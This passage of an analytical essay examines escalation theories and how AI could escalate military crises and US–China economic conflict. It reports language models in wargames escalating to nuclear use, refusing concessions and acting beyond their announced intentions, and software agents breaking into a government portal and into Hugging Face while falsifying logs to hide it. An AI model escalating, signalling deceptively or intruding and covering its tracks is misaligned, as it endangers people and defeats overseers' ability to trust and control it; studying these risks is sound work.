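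The model treats the coefficients as fixed, whereas Pruitt and Kim's account implies that fighting raises them. A conflict could start with a reaction coefficient of 0.9 and reach 1.1 as militants replace moderates. Settling the original grievance would end the conflict at the start but not later, because at 1.1 any existing level of arms keeps the race going.

### What automation could change

Richardson remarked that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Automated systems that respond to each other without waiting for a person might fit this description better than the governments he studied. This has happened to some extent in markets, where automated selling contributed to the flash crash of 2010. The claim that automated military systems would behave this way is an inference from the model.

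Software could speed up the whole process or strengthen only the reactions, with different effects. Suppose that both sides react with a strength of 0.6, so that they settle at 2.5. If automation doubles the speed of everything, including restraint and the response to grievances, they still settle at 2.5 but get there in half the time. If it doubles only the reactions, to 1.2, growth has no limit. The danger in this model is therefore that automation speeds up retaliation but not the human decisions that could restrain it.

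If only one side automates, and its reaction rises to 1.2 while the other's stays at 0.6, arms levels settle at about 7.9 for the side that automates and 5.7 for the other. The side that did not automate ends up with more than twice the arms it had before. By the same arithmetic, one side can stop a runaway race alone. If both react at 1.1 and one cuts its reaction to 0.5, the levels settle at about 4.7 for its opponent and 3.3 for itself.

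James Johnson expects AI to shorten the time for de-escalation, in effect assuming that it will speed up reactions more than restraint. That is plausible for missile defence, where waiting can be fatal. But it may be wrong elsewhere, since software could also check a suspicious report or draft a reassuring message faster than officials can. The equations show why the balance between reaction and restraint matters, but not how AI will change it.

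### A formula for the timing of attacks

If feedback drives many kinds of conflict, they might grow along similar curves. The physicist Neil Johnson and his collaborators claim that they do. In the journal *Science*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported that the time between fatal attacks by insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, and by terrorist groups worldwide, indicates how fast later attacks will come. A preprint by the same team, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, gives the method in detail. The team counted "fatal days", on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a province, and fitted the intervals between them with a formula:

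τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the interval between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the nth interval, and b is the rate of escalation. With a first interval of 100 days and b = 0.5, the fourth interval is 50 days, the twenty-fifth is 20 and the hundredth is 10. If b is zero the intervals stay the same, and if it is negative they lengthen.

Provinces with a longer first interval had a higher b. A straight line relating b to the logarithm of τ₁ accounted for about 90% of the variation in b among Afghan provinces, although they differed in geography, tribes and troop numbers. Johnson and colleagues could therefore estimate the later course of a conflict from its first two fatal days. For example, a first interval of 100 days implies a b of about 0.57, so the tenth interval should be about 27 days. They report that even their worst predictions were of the right order of magnitude. That is impressive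 for so little input, but errors of that size could still leave a commander expecting an attack months too early or too late.

They explain the pattern as a race between the insurgents and a slower army. The insurgents are the Red Queen, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place, and the army is the Blue King. Each fatal day raises or lowers the Queen's lead at random, like a coin toss. After n tosses the lead is typically about the square root of n, so 10 after 100 tosses and 20 after 400. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals shrink with b = 0.5, roughly the middle of the observed values. The value of b would be 1 or more if the army never adapted, and near zero if it matched every advance. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse, which the team attributes to the army being ahead there.

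The group later extended the claim beyond insurgency. *Simple mathematical formula describes human struggles* (2013), a University of Miami press release about the group's paper in *Scientific Reports*, compares babies crying at their parents with Polish rioters confronting a communist government, and cyberattacks on American technology firms with predatory trading in General Electric shares. Pacific Standard's *The Math Equation That Explains David and Goliath* adds strikes and sexual assaults to the list. It also reports that the frequency of events falls with their size raised to the power of about 2.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about 300 times rarer. Michael Spagat, an economist on the team, said that the fit was not always perfect, and Neil Johnson could not explain why the civil war in Angola fit so poorly.

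If this is right, it comes closer to a single theory of escalation than anything in the bargaining literature, but it would cover only some conflicts. Neil Johnson told Pacific Standard that the pattern applies to contests between a small, adaptable side and a large, sluggish one, and that wars between equal armies behave differently. The theory would not cover a naval crisis between the United States and China, or most of a trade war between them.

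### One curve, several causes

The data behind the *Science* paper drew early criticism. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on a political science blog, calculated that the paper's 440 fatal roadside-bomb attacks in Afghanistan were only about 2% of the bombs insurgents had planted there, and that the share for Iraq was about 1.4%. The study also left out attacks on civilians and local security forces, and ignored the contest for civilian support that many scholars regard as central to such wars. Neil Johnson's team excluded non-fatal attacks on soldiers because they happened almost every day and so showed no change in timing. As a result, the curve describes how often insurgents killed soldiers, and is much weaker evidence about how violent the conflict was as a whole.

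A larger problem is that different processes can produce the same curve. Clauset and Gleditsch also found that terrorist groups attack more often as they gain experience, but they attribute this to recruitment, since a group with more members can mount more attacks whether or not its opponent reacts. Johnson (2011), in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, replied that nobody has reliable numbers of insurgents in each province, and that recruitment is only one way for insurgents to extend their lead over their opponent. He argued that his theory holds whatever makes the lead change.

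This reply defends the formula, which can still forecast attacks without identifying their cause, but makes it less useful for prevention, because the right response depends on that cause. A government should try to make joining less attractive if recruitment drives the attacks, but it needs better armour if better bombs drive them.

Two extensions of the work raise doubts about whether the curve reflects feedback between opponents. In the study of crying babies, researchers told the parents not to respond. The babies' outbursts still followed the curve, so it apparently does not require an opponent who reacts. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) fits the same formula to drone strikes, where the attacker is the stronger side and its targets have no air defences. It explains the escalation mainly by investment that adds to the attacker's own resources. This feedback occurs within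 one side, and the escalating side is the stronger one, not the agile underdog of the original theory facing a sluggish giant.

Other researchers have found patterns in the timing of violence and explained them in other ways. In *Universal bursty behaviour in human violent conflicts*, Picoli, del Castillo-Mussot and colleagues (2014) found a common pattern in the intervals between violent events in Iraq, Afghanistan and Northern Ireland, and took it as a sign of hierarchical organisation in size and time. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of states between 1816 and 2014 and found that the lengths of peace between their conflicts also follow a power law. That result concerns the onset of new conflicts, so it can't show that wars grow as insurgencies do.

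When an earlier study of nine wars by Neil Johnson's group appeared, Clauset told Scientific American, in *Modellers claim wars are predictable*, that several equally plausible explanations usually fit one pattern of social behaviour. Johnson agreed that there could be other explanations, but said his was the only model his group had found that explained the data. That is a fair reason to keep testing the model, but not to base policy on it.

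Some studies have found direct evidence that opponents react to each other. *Saving Human Lives* (2014), a review of research on crises and conflict, cites findings that Israelis and Palestinians each responded to the other's attacks. But it cautions that the mechanisms among groups and individuals may be specific to each conflict, even where the overall patterns look alike.

### Retaliation that doesn't grow

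Reacting to an opponent is also not enough to make a conflict escalate. In one experiment, partners in couples played a game in which they chose how strong a blast to give each other. *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* reports a correlation of 0.44 between each blast and the next, but no rise in blast levels over the game. The researchers had expected a rise. In Richardson's terms, the partners' retaliation coefficient was too small for runaway growth. It would be rash to generalise from couples in a laboratory to armies, but the result shows that evidence of tit-for-tat is not enough to establish escalation.

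Real violence also slows down. In Iraq, the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge, and Neil Johnson's team had to analyse the later period separately. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* finds that attacks came faster during the first half of the lead-up to a very deadly attack, then slowed during the second half, possibly because a large attack takes longer to prepare. If so, a longer interval may mean that a large attack is being prepared, and someone watching only the pace of attacks could wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

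Defenders of the theory can accommodate these cases. Richardson's equations allow for races that stop, and in the Red Queen model the side that is ahead can lose its lead. Clauset and colleagues' finding that annual war deaths are about as likely to fall tenfold as to rise tenfold is also compatible with feedback, if the strength of reactions keeps changing. But then the causes of those changes, such as a new commander or an empty treasury, explain most of what happens, and the equations don't include them.

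### When firmness calms and when it inflames

Jervis contrasted his spiral model with a deterrence model. In a spiral, both sides mainly want security, so threats frighten the opponent into arming, while reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor that keeps pushing until it meets resistance, so firmness helps and concessions encourage it. The usual examples are the First World War for the spiral model and Hitler's expansion in the 1930s for the deterrence model. Jervis did not think either model fit every conflict. The choice between them depends largely on the opponent's intentions.

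In Richardson's equations, a frightened opponent has a positive coefficient l and adds arms when its rival does, while an opponent that firmness deters has a negative l and reduces its arms. When the firm side reacts at 1.1, arms levels settle at about 1.4 for it and 0.3 for an opponent that reacts at −0.5, but both levels grow without limit if the opponent also reacts at 1.1.

Feedback was attractive as a single theory because it could explain escalation without asking what the parties want. Probably the most serious objection is that nobody can know the sign of the coefficient, meaning whether force makes an opponent back down or escalate, without some idea of what that opponent wants. The same problem arises in a riot, where a police charge may scare off looters and enrage protesters on the same street. An automated system that always answered force with force would deter one opponent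 and provoke another.

A defender of the theory can reply that officials can use it to decide what to measure. They can look at how an opponent responded to earlier moves, and make a small conciliatory gesture before a large one. This is sensible advice for a slow arms race or a trade dispute, where each side has months to learn from the other's behaviour. It's much less useful to a captain who has two minutes to decide and may have seen only one move.

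The three harms also involve different kinds of feedback. In the naval crisis and the trade war, two opponents respond to each other. In a market collapse, sellers respond to falling prices rather than to an opponent. Similarly, a crowd can grow before the police do anything, because people join once enough others have.

Remedies based on feedback theories have more in common with one another than those based on bargaining theory. A trading halt, a hotline call before returning fire and an order to police to hold back all interrupt a quick reaction. A pause is therefore the best candidate for a shared remedy, at least where events move fast. It would help little in a dispute over export controls, where officials already have time to reflect and still retaliate. Neil Johnson's own proposal to infiltrate small groups of attackers before they merge into large ones is narrower still. It might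 work against guerrilla cells, but it has no obvious use when share prices are falling.

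## Separate models: how AI can escalate a military crisis

Bargaining and feedback theories both assume that opponents already know they are in a conflict. They don't explain how a government comes to believe that a missile is approaching or that a foreign ship is carrying weapons. In a military crisis, those beliefs come from sensors and analysts, and a chain of command turns them into orders. The separate-models view holds that preventing escalation depends on the details of this process, which has no counterpart in markets or crowds.

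Armed forces run warning systems around the clock because a surprise attack could destroy them, and they accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. A chain of command lets one officer's order commit a whole country, but it also gives other officers a chance to stop a mistake. Force posture, meaning where a country keeps its weapons and how quickly it can use them, determines how long its leaders can wait. An enemy can destroy missiles in known silos, so leaders may feel they have to launch them within minutes of a warning, whereas submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate a week later. Nuclear weapons also create a threshold that no country has crossed in war since 1945, and one decision to cross it could change the scale of a conflict in a way that no tariff or act of street violence can.

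### From a report to a rival's response

A sensor or an informant produces a report, and an analyst interprets it. A commander decides what to do, a unit carries out the order, and the rival tries to work out what the action meant. The rival then responds, and the first side has a new report to interpret. AI can be used at every step, though the evidence for its effects varies.

| Step | What can go wrong | Where AI enters | Evidence so far |
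|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or report | A radar echo suggests a threat that isn't there | Software detects and classifies objects | Inferred from false alarms without AI |
| Analyst | A guess reaches commanders as a finding | Chatbots combine sources and draft reports | One reported case, from unnamed sources |
| Commander | An officer acts before checking | Software recommends responses | Simulated |
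| Action | A weapon or program does more than anyone ordered | Autonomous weapons and software agents | Observed in computer intrusions outside a military crisis |
| Rival's reading | The rival takes an accident for an attack | The rival's own software interprets the move | Simulated |

A false alarm causes a fight only if it passes through every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose a country has ten serious false alarms a year, its officers act on one in twenty, and the rival shoots back after one such action in five. On average, the two sides would exchange fire by mistake 10 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. In a tense standoff, the same officers might act on one alarm in five, and the rival might shoot back half the time. The rate would then be one exchange a year, with the same number of false alarms. A false alarm that passed harmlessly in a quiet year is therefore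 weak evidence of what would happen during a crisis.

AI could raise or lower these numbers. If it tripled the false alarms but helped officers reject more of them, so that they acted on only one in forty, the quiet-year rate would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. If it improved the checking by the same amount but added no false alarms, the rate would fall to 0.05. The numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they illustrate why anyone who says that AI "speeds up war" needs to specify which step it changes and by how much.

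### Threats to nuclear forces that nobody intended

Some dangerous steps do not start with an error. The American political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that a conventional war could threaten a country's nuclear forces even if its enemy did not intend to. In a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, Western navies hunting Soviet submarines in northern waters might have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles. Western aircraft attacking air defences might have destroyed radars that the Soviet Union also needed to detect a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders would have seen their ability to retaliate shrinking, without knowing whether NATO intended this. They might then have used nuclear weapons while they still could.

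Posen attributed this danger to the security dilemma, the confusion of battle and the preference of many armed forces for offensive plans. Each side could be following a sensible conventional plan, and the danger would come from how the two plans interacted.

James Johnson applied the same reasoning to AI in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2022). For example, software that combines data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors might help a navy find a rival's warships. If it could also find missile submarines, the rival would have to worry about its nuclear deterrent, even if the navy had bought the software only to protect its own ships. The rival might respond by moving its missiles or authorising local commanders to fire them, and either step could look like preparation for an attack. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), Johnson adds that AI reasoning that people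 cannot follow could disrupt the careful signals nuclear powers use to show restraint.

This is an inference. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in 1999 and 2025, and neither used them. Those conflicts were short and limited, so they don't test Posen's claim about a large war. It is also uncertain whether AI would help the side that searches more than the side that hides, since a navy can use software to plan quieter routes for its submarines or to produce decoys.

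Still, Posen's argument is a strong reason to give military harm its own model. In his argument, the target matters more than the amount of violence. Destroying one early-warning radar could be more dangerous than destroying a hundred tanks, and a theory based only on how strongly each side reacts to the other would not account for that difference.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The closest thing to an observed case of AI causing a military crisis became public on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN how a false report nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report, which circulated that spring during the American war with Iran, claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

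Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relay CNN's account of how this happened. A special operations analyst got information about the ship's cargo manifest from a command in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officers elsewhere treated the report as ordinary intelligence and began to prepare an operation.

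Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the error about the cargo. They then called off the operation.

This whole account comes from people CNN did not name. Four sources described the move to intercept the ship, but published summaries disagree about how many described the boarding party. Hindustan Times says two, and Ynetnews says all four. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not reply to CNN's questions. The account is specific enough to take seriously, but it has no official confirmation.

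One source said that the report "almost started a war". That claim depends on what China would have done, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the Americans nearly boarded the ship. American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it claimed that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during the Iran war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, but a war with China would still have required several further decisions.

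The *Yinhe* also shows that analysts can misjudge a cargo without a chatbot. AI's particular contribution in 2026 may have been to make a weak conclusion look finished. An analyst's hesitation normally shows in the report, where an experienced reader notices it, but it is hidden when software produces the standard headings and confident phrasing. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the system was under direct human supervision throughout. This supervision was not enough, because the analyst missed the error and the readers did not know to look for one.

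The case is also hard to place in the usual classification of escalation by intention. The false report was an accident, but the boarding would have been a deliberate act by officers who believed they were stopping a weapons shipment. A model of military crises has to allow for a mistake at one stage leading to a deliberate decision at the next.

### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI advice might affect a military crisis, some researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulations of eight countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and a few simulations ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and the study matters mostly because it prompted others to examine the risk of escalation more closely.

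Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models to simulate nuclear crises between two fictional powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The study ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither model could see the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 available actions formed a ladder, adapted from Herman Kahn's, that ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

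In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games too. Signalling involves no nuclear attack, but press accounts disagree about what the 95% figure measures, probably because the two results share it. Full strategic war was much rarer than tactical use.

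| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models also never chose any of the eight options in the tournament that were concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other chose a less aggressive action only 25% of the time.

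GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. A test with only open-ended crises would have made it look safe. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

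In the simulation, the result of an accident depended on how high the player's chosen action was on the escalation ladder. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of going wrong, in which case the program replaced it with an action one to three rungs higher. The opponent saw the new action but not that it was an accident. At those rates, a player who takes ten such actions has a 40–80% chance of at least one accident. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war, it had chosen a less severe action and an accident raised it to that level. The same accident after a nuclear alert would have produced a stronger threat or a limited strike.

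Opponents did not know when an action was accidental, which resembles a real problem but also gave players something to exploit. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that this could be useful. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them in 60–70% of cases at higher levels. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's early announcements would have been badly misled later.

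The rules of Payne's simulation help explain some of the aggression. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. The simulation also assigned one country the role of aggressor and gave one leader a high tolerance for risk. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that follows such instructions may escalate because the game rewards it, whereas real leaders also have to consider what would be left of their country afterwards.

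In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and got a very different result. At first the models set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

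This suggests that the objective matters more than any general tendency of the models to escalate. Others blame the escalation on training data full of Cold War writing about threats and deterrence, and League and Dawson don't claim to have refuted them. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also let the models set their own goals and didn't offer a menu of actions, and they can't tell which difference mattered.

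How to prevent escalation depends on what causes it. If the cause is training data, developers need to change the models. If it is the objectives given to the models, an officer could make a restrained model dangerous with one badly chosen instruction, and tests without that instruction would not reveal the risk. If it is the menu, some of the escalation comes from the experiment and may not occur when a model gives open-ended advice.

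Comparing the models with people helps to separate the models' behaviour from the effects of the game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave language models and human experts the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for a team's decisions. When the researchers described the players' backgrounds and preferences, the models failed to reflect them.

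Some evidence suggests that language models handle crises differently from experts, but it doesn't show that they would always be more warlike. Human wargames are also an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson point out, they push players towards action more than reality does. No one in these studies had to decide whether to accept a model's advice. As Payne notes, nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the more useful experiment would give human commanders an AI adviser and compare their choices with those of commanders who had none.

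### Drones, cyberattacks and restraint

Some military technologies seem to make escalation less likely after an incident. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg put teams of national security professionals through similar crises but varied whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. Teams that lost a drone tended to respond less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. When no one has died, leaders face less pressure to retaliate.

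In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He may have had other reasons, but restraint was easier to defend because the drone had no crew.

Drones may still cause more incidents, because commanders are more willing to risk a drone than a pilot. Uncrewed weapons could therefore make small clashes more common but less likely to grow. The total risk depends on the size of each effect. If drones tripled the number of shoot-downs but made each one a fifth as likely to lead to further fighting, the total risk would fall by 40%. If they only halved that likelihood, the total risk would rise by 50%.

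Something similar may apply to cyberattacks. In a survey experiment on the American public, Kreps and Schneider (2019) found less support for military retaliation after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when people judged the damage to be comparable. Schneider had seen similar reluctance among players in wargames at the US Naval War College. Members of the public don't make military decisions, but the two results together suggest that people respond to the kind of attack as well as to the amount of harm it does.

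Software agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, have begun to cause real incidents. In 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal for health data. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia disclosed the breach, and describes no retaliation. This fits the idea that governments can tell an accident from an attack, but it is weak evidence because Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion.

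China might be much less willing to accept that explanation. VOA also describes how nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If agents did that inside a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, it would look to investigators like a deliberate, concealed American operation. Investigators might need weeks to establish the truth, and commanders would have to decide how to respond long before then.

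The research on restraint and Posen's argument can both be right, because the drone and cyber studies mostly concern losses that a country can absorb, while Posen was concerned with losses that would leave it unable to retaliate. A country can easily forgive the shooting down of a surveillance drone, but a drone tracking one of its missile submarines could be alarming even though it has no crew. Similarly, a cyberattack on a health portal is embarrassing, while one on a missile-warning network could make leaders think that an attack was about to follow.

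### Checks, time and a direct line

The case of the Chinese ship suggests that the most practical remedy is to check important reports before acting on them. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 ships are carrying weapons parts, and that a screening tool flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will produce about 110 alerts, of which only 10 are correct. Most of the alerts from a tool that sounds 99% reliable can therefore be wrong when it searches for something rare. If analysts compare each alert with the original documents and reject 95% of the false ones, about 15 alerts will be left, and two-thirds of them will be correct.

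The second check has to be independent of the first. In the ship case, the second use of AI only reformatted the original conclusion, which made the report look more reliable than it was. A label stating that AI had contributed would have given readers a reason to go back to the manifest. According to officials cited by Hindustan Times, the US government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information. Such a standard would cost little compared with a new weapons system, though analysts may come to ignore a label that appears on every report.

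Commanders also need time to check an AI's analysis. The American armed forces are trying to make decisions faster, partly because they fear falling behind China, and Ynetnews reports that a Pentagon strategy announced in January 2026 would give AI tools to roughly 3 million staff. Faster analysis could give commanders more time to think if they kept their old deadlines, but if they shorten the deadlines too, they will only have to rely on the AI sooner.

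A slower procedure relieves only some kinds of time pressure. The captain with a false missile warning has too little time to find out what is true. In Payne's deadline games, the models went through the same steps each turn however close the deadline was, and the pressure came from the prospect of a permanent loss. More time to think might not have helped them. A real government in that position would need to postpone the deadline or reach a settlement that made losing less permanent.

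Weapons that can survive an attack give a country time to confirm a warning before responding. Military planners can also avoid striking radars or submarines that their opponent needs for nuclear retaliation, as Posen's argument implies. This may put them at a disadvantage in the conventional war, and commanders who are losing aircraft to a radar won't easily give up the right to destroy it. Neither measure has an obvious use in a trade war or a riot.

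The United States and China have also discussed how to communicate when something goes wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because Chinese officials regarded American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. The two governments still agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement covers the most dangerous decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, but not the use of AI in the analysis or sensors that might influence it.

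In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese government to AI. The two governments also established a dialogue on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due in November.

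The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying the dialogue had begun, and reported that the two countries were establishing the channel. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as under development.

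The channel would need reporting rules as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger for a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. A threshold that high might exclude a small intrusion that looks like preparation for a larger one. But lowering it would produce so many messages that officials might stop treating them as urgent, and each message could reveal a weakness to a rival.

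The channel is better suited to a runaway agent than to a mistaken analyst. The Americans preparing the operation against the Chinese ship did not learn that AI was involved until shortly before the operation was due to start, so until then they would have had no AI incident to report. They could have asked China about the cargo through ordinary diplomatic channels, but that would have warned the crew if the report had been true. After a mistaken boarding, a quick explanation might have kept Beijing from assuming the worst, if Chinese leaders believed it.

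## Separate models: how AI can escalate economic conflict and market collapse

A quick explanation might calm China after a mistaken boarding at sea, but it would do little in a trade war, where each government publishes its measures and the other understands them well enough. In a market collapse, there may be nobody to explain to. AI also plays different roles in these two kinds of economic harm. In economic coercion, AI is mostly the subject of the dispute, because governments are fighting over the chips it runs on and the metals that chips and weapons need. In financial markets, software makes many of the trades.

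### Power over a network

Governments have always been able to stop trading with an enemy. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a different kind of power, which comes from a country's position in a network. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few hubs, partly because a hub becomes more useful as more firms join it. SWIFT, for example, carries the messages that banks around the world use to arrange transfers. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

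A government with legal authority over a network hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government also needs domestic institutions that let it give companies the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, provided the allies agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off.

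Advanced chips give the United States a similar position, because the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. China's strength is in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but refined 91%. Refining is therefore the tighter chokepoint, and a country that opens its own mine may still have to send the ore to China for refining. Farrell and Newman distinguish their theory from the older idea of dependence on a single supplier, and rare earths arguably fit the older idea better. But the controls China announced in October 2025 also covered some goods that foreign factories make with Chinese materials, which is closer to control of a network.

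The theory explains who can hurt whom, but not when a government will use this power or whether its target will respond in kind. Farrell and Newman argued against the liberal view that economic networks discourage coercion by making countries depend on each other. The dispute between the United States and China gives both views some support, since each government has used its chokepoint and each has also backed down when the other used its own.

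### Chips and rare earths

A move in this dispute could be retaliation, an attempt to gain bargaining leverage, or a response to politics at home. The motive matters because a concession from the other side might prevent a move made for leverage, but probably not one aimed at a domestic audience.

| Date | Move | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts exports of advanced chips to China | To keep a technological lead |
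| December 2024 | US expands the restrictions, and China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Retaliation by China |
| April 2025 | US announces tariffs on most of the world, and China controls exports of seven rare earths | Domestic politics and bargaining by the US, retaliation by China |
| September–October 2025 | US extends its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and China announces much wider rare-earth controls | Retaliation and bargaining by China |
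| 30 October 2025 | Both agree in Busan, South Korea, to suspend their latest measures | Bargaining (easing) |
| May–September 2026 | Two summits produce a joint Board of Trade and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each side's goods | Bargaining (easing) |
| 9 November 2026 | Both extend the truce to 10 January 2027 | Bargaining (easing) |
| 16 November 2026 | US restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in other countries | Mostly domestic politics |
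| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension of its December 2024 ban by two months | Bargaining (easing) |
| 25 November 2026 | US proposes a 20% tariff on Chinese goods | To replace tariffs that a court struck down, and bargaining |
| 30 November 2026 | China controls exports of advanced robots, and the US warns companies about doing business in China | Disputed |

The clearest retaliation came in December 2024, when China banned exports of the metals a day after the American restrictions. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that most observers saw the ban as a response.

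The exchange in autumn 2025 is harder to classify. The United States extended its blacklist on 29 September, China announced the rare-earth controls on 9 October, and Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff from 1 November. The exchange looked like runaway escalation in mid-October, but Trump and Xi Jinping had a deal three weeks after the rare-earth announcement. The United States suspended the blacklist extension and cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%, while China suspended the October controls and promised to buy soybeans. Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*, relaying CNBC, quotes an analyst who thought China had used the controls successfully to get tariffs reduced. The controls began as retaliation, but they may also have been a bargaining move from the start, or may have become one once they worked.

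Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) notes that China left the April controls in place, and interprets this as keeping valuable leverage for negotiations. However, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*, the White House said that new general licences would in effect remove those controls as well.

Politics in Washington strongly influenced the American chip rule of November 2026. The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that the Commerce Department, which had been criticized for weak enforcement, wrote it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule could also be read as a bargaining move, since *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or restricts Chinese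 technology shortly before meeting Xi. But a government planning to bargain would normally know who was going to negotiate, and an economist interviewed in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said that Chinese officials could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom they could talk to.

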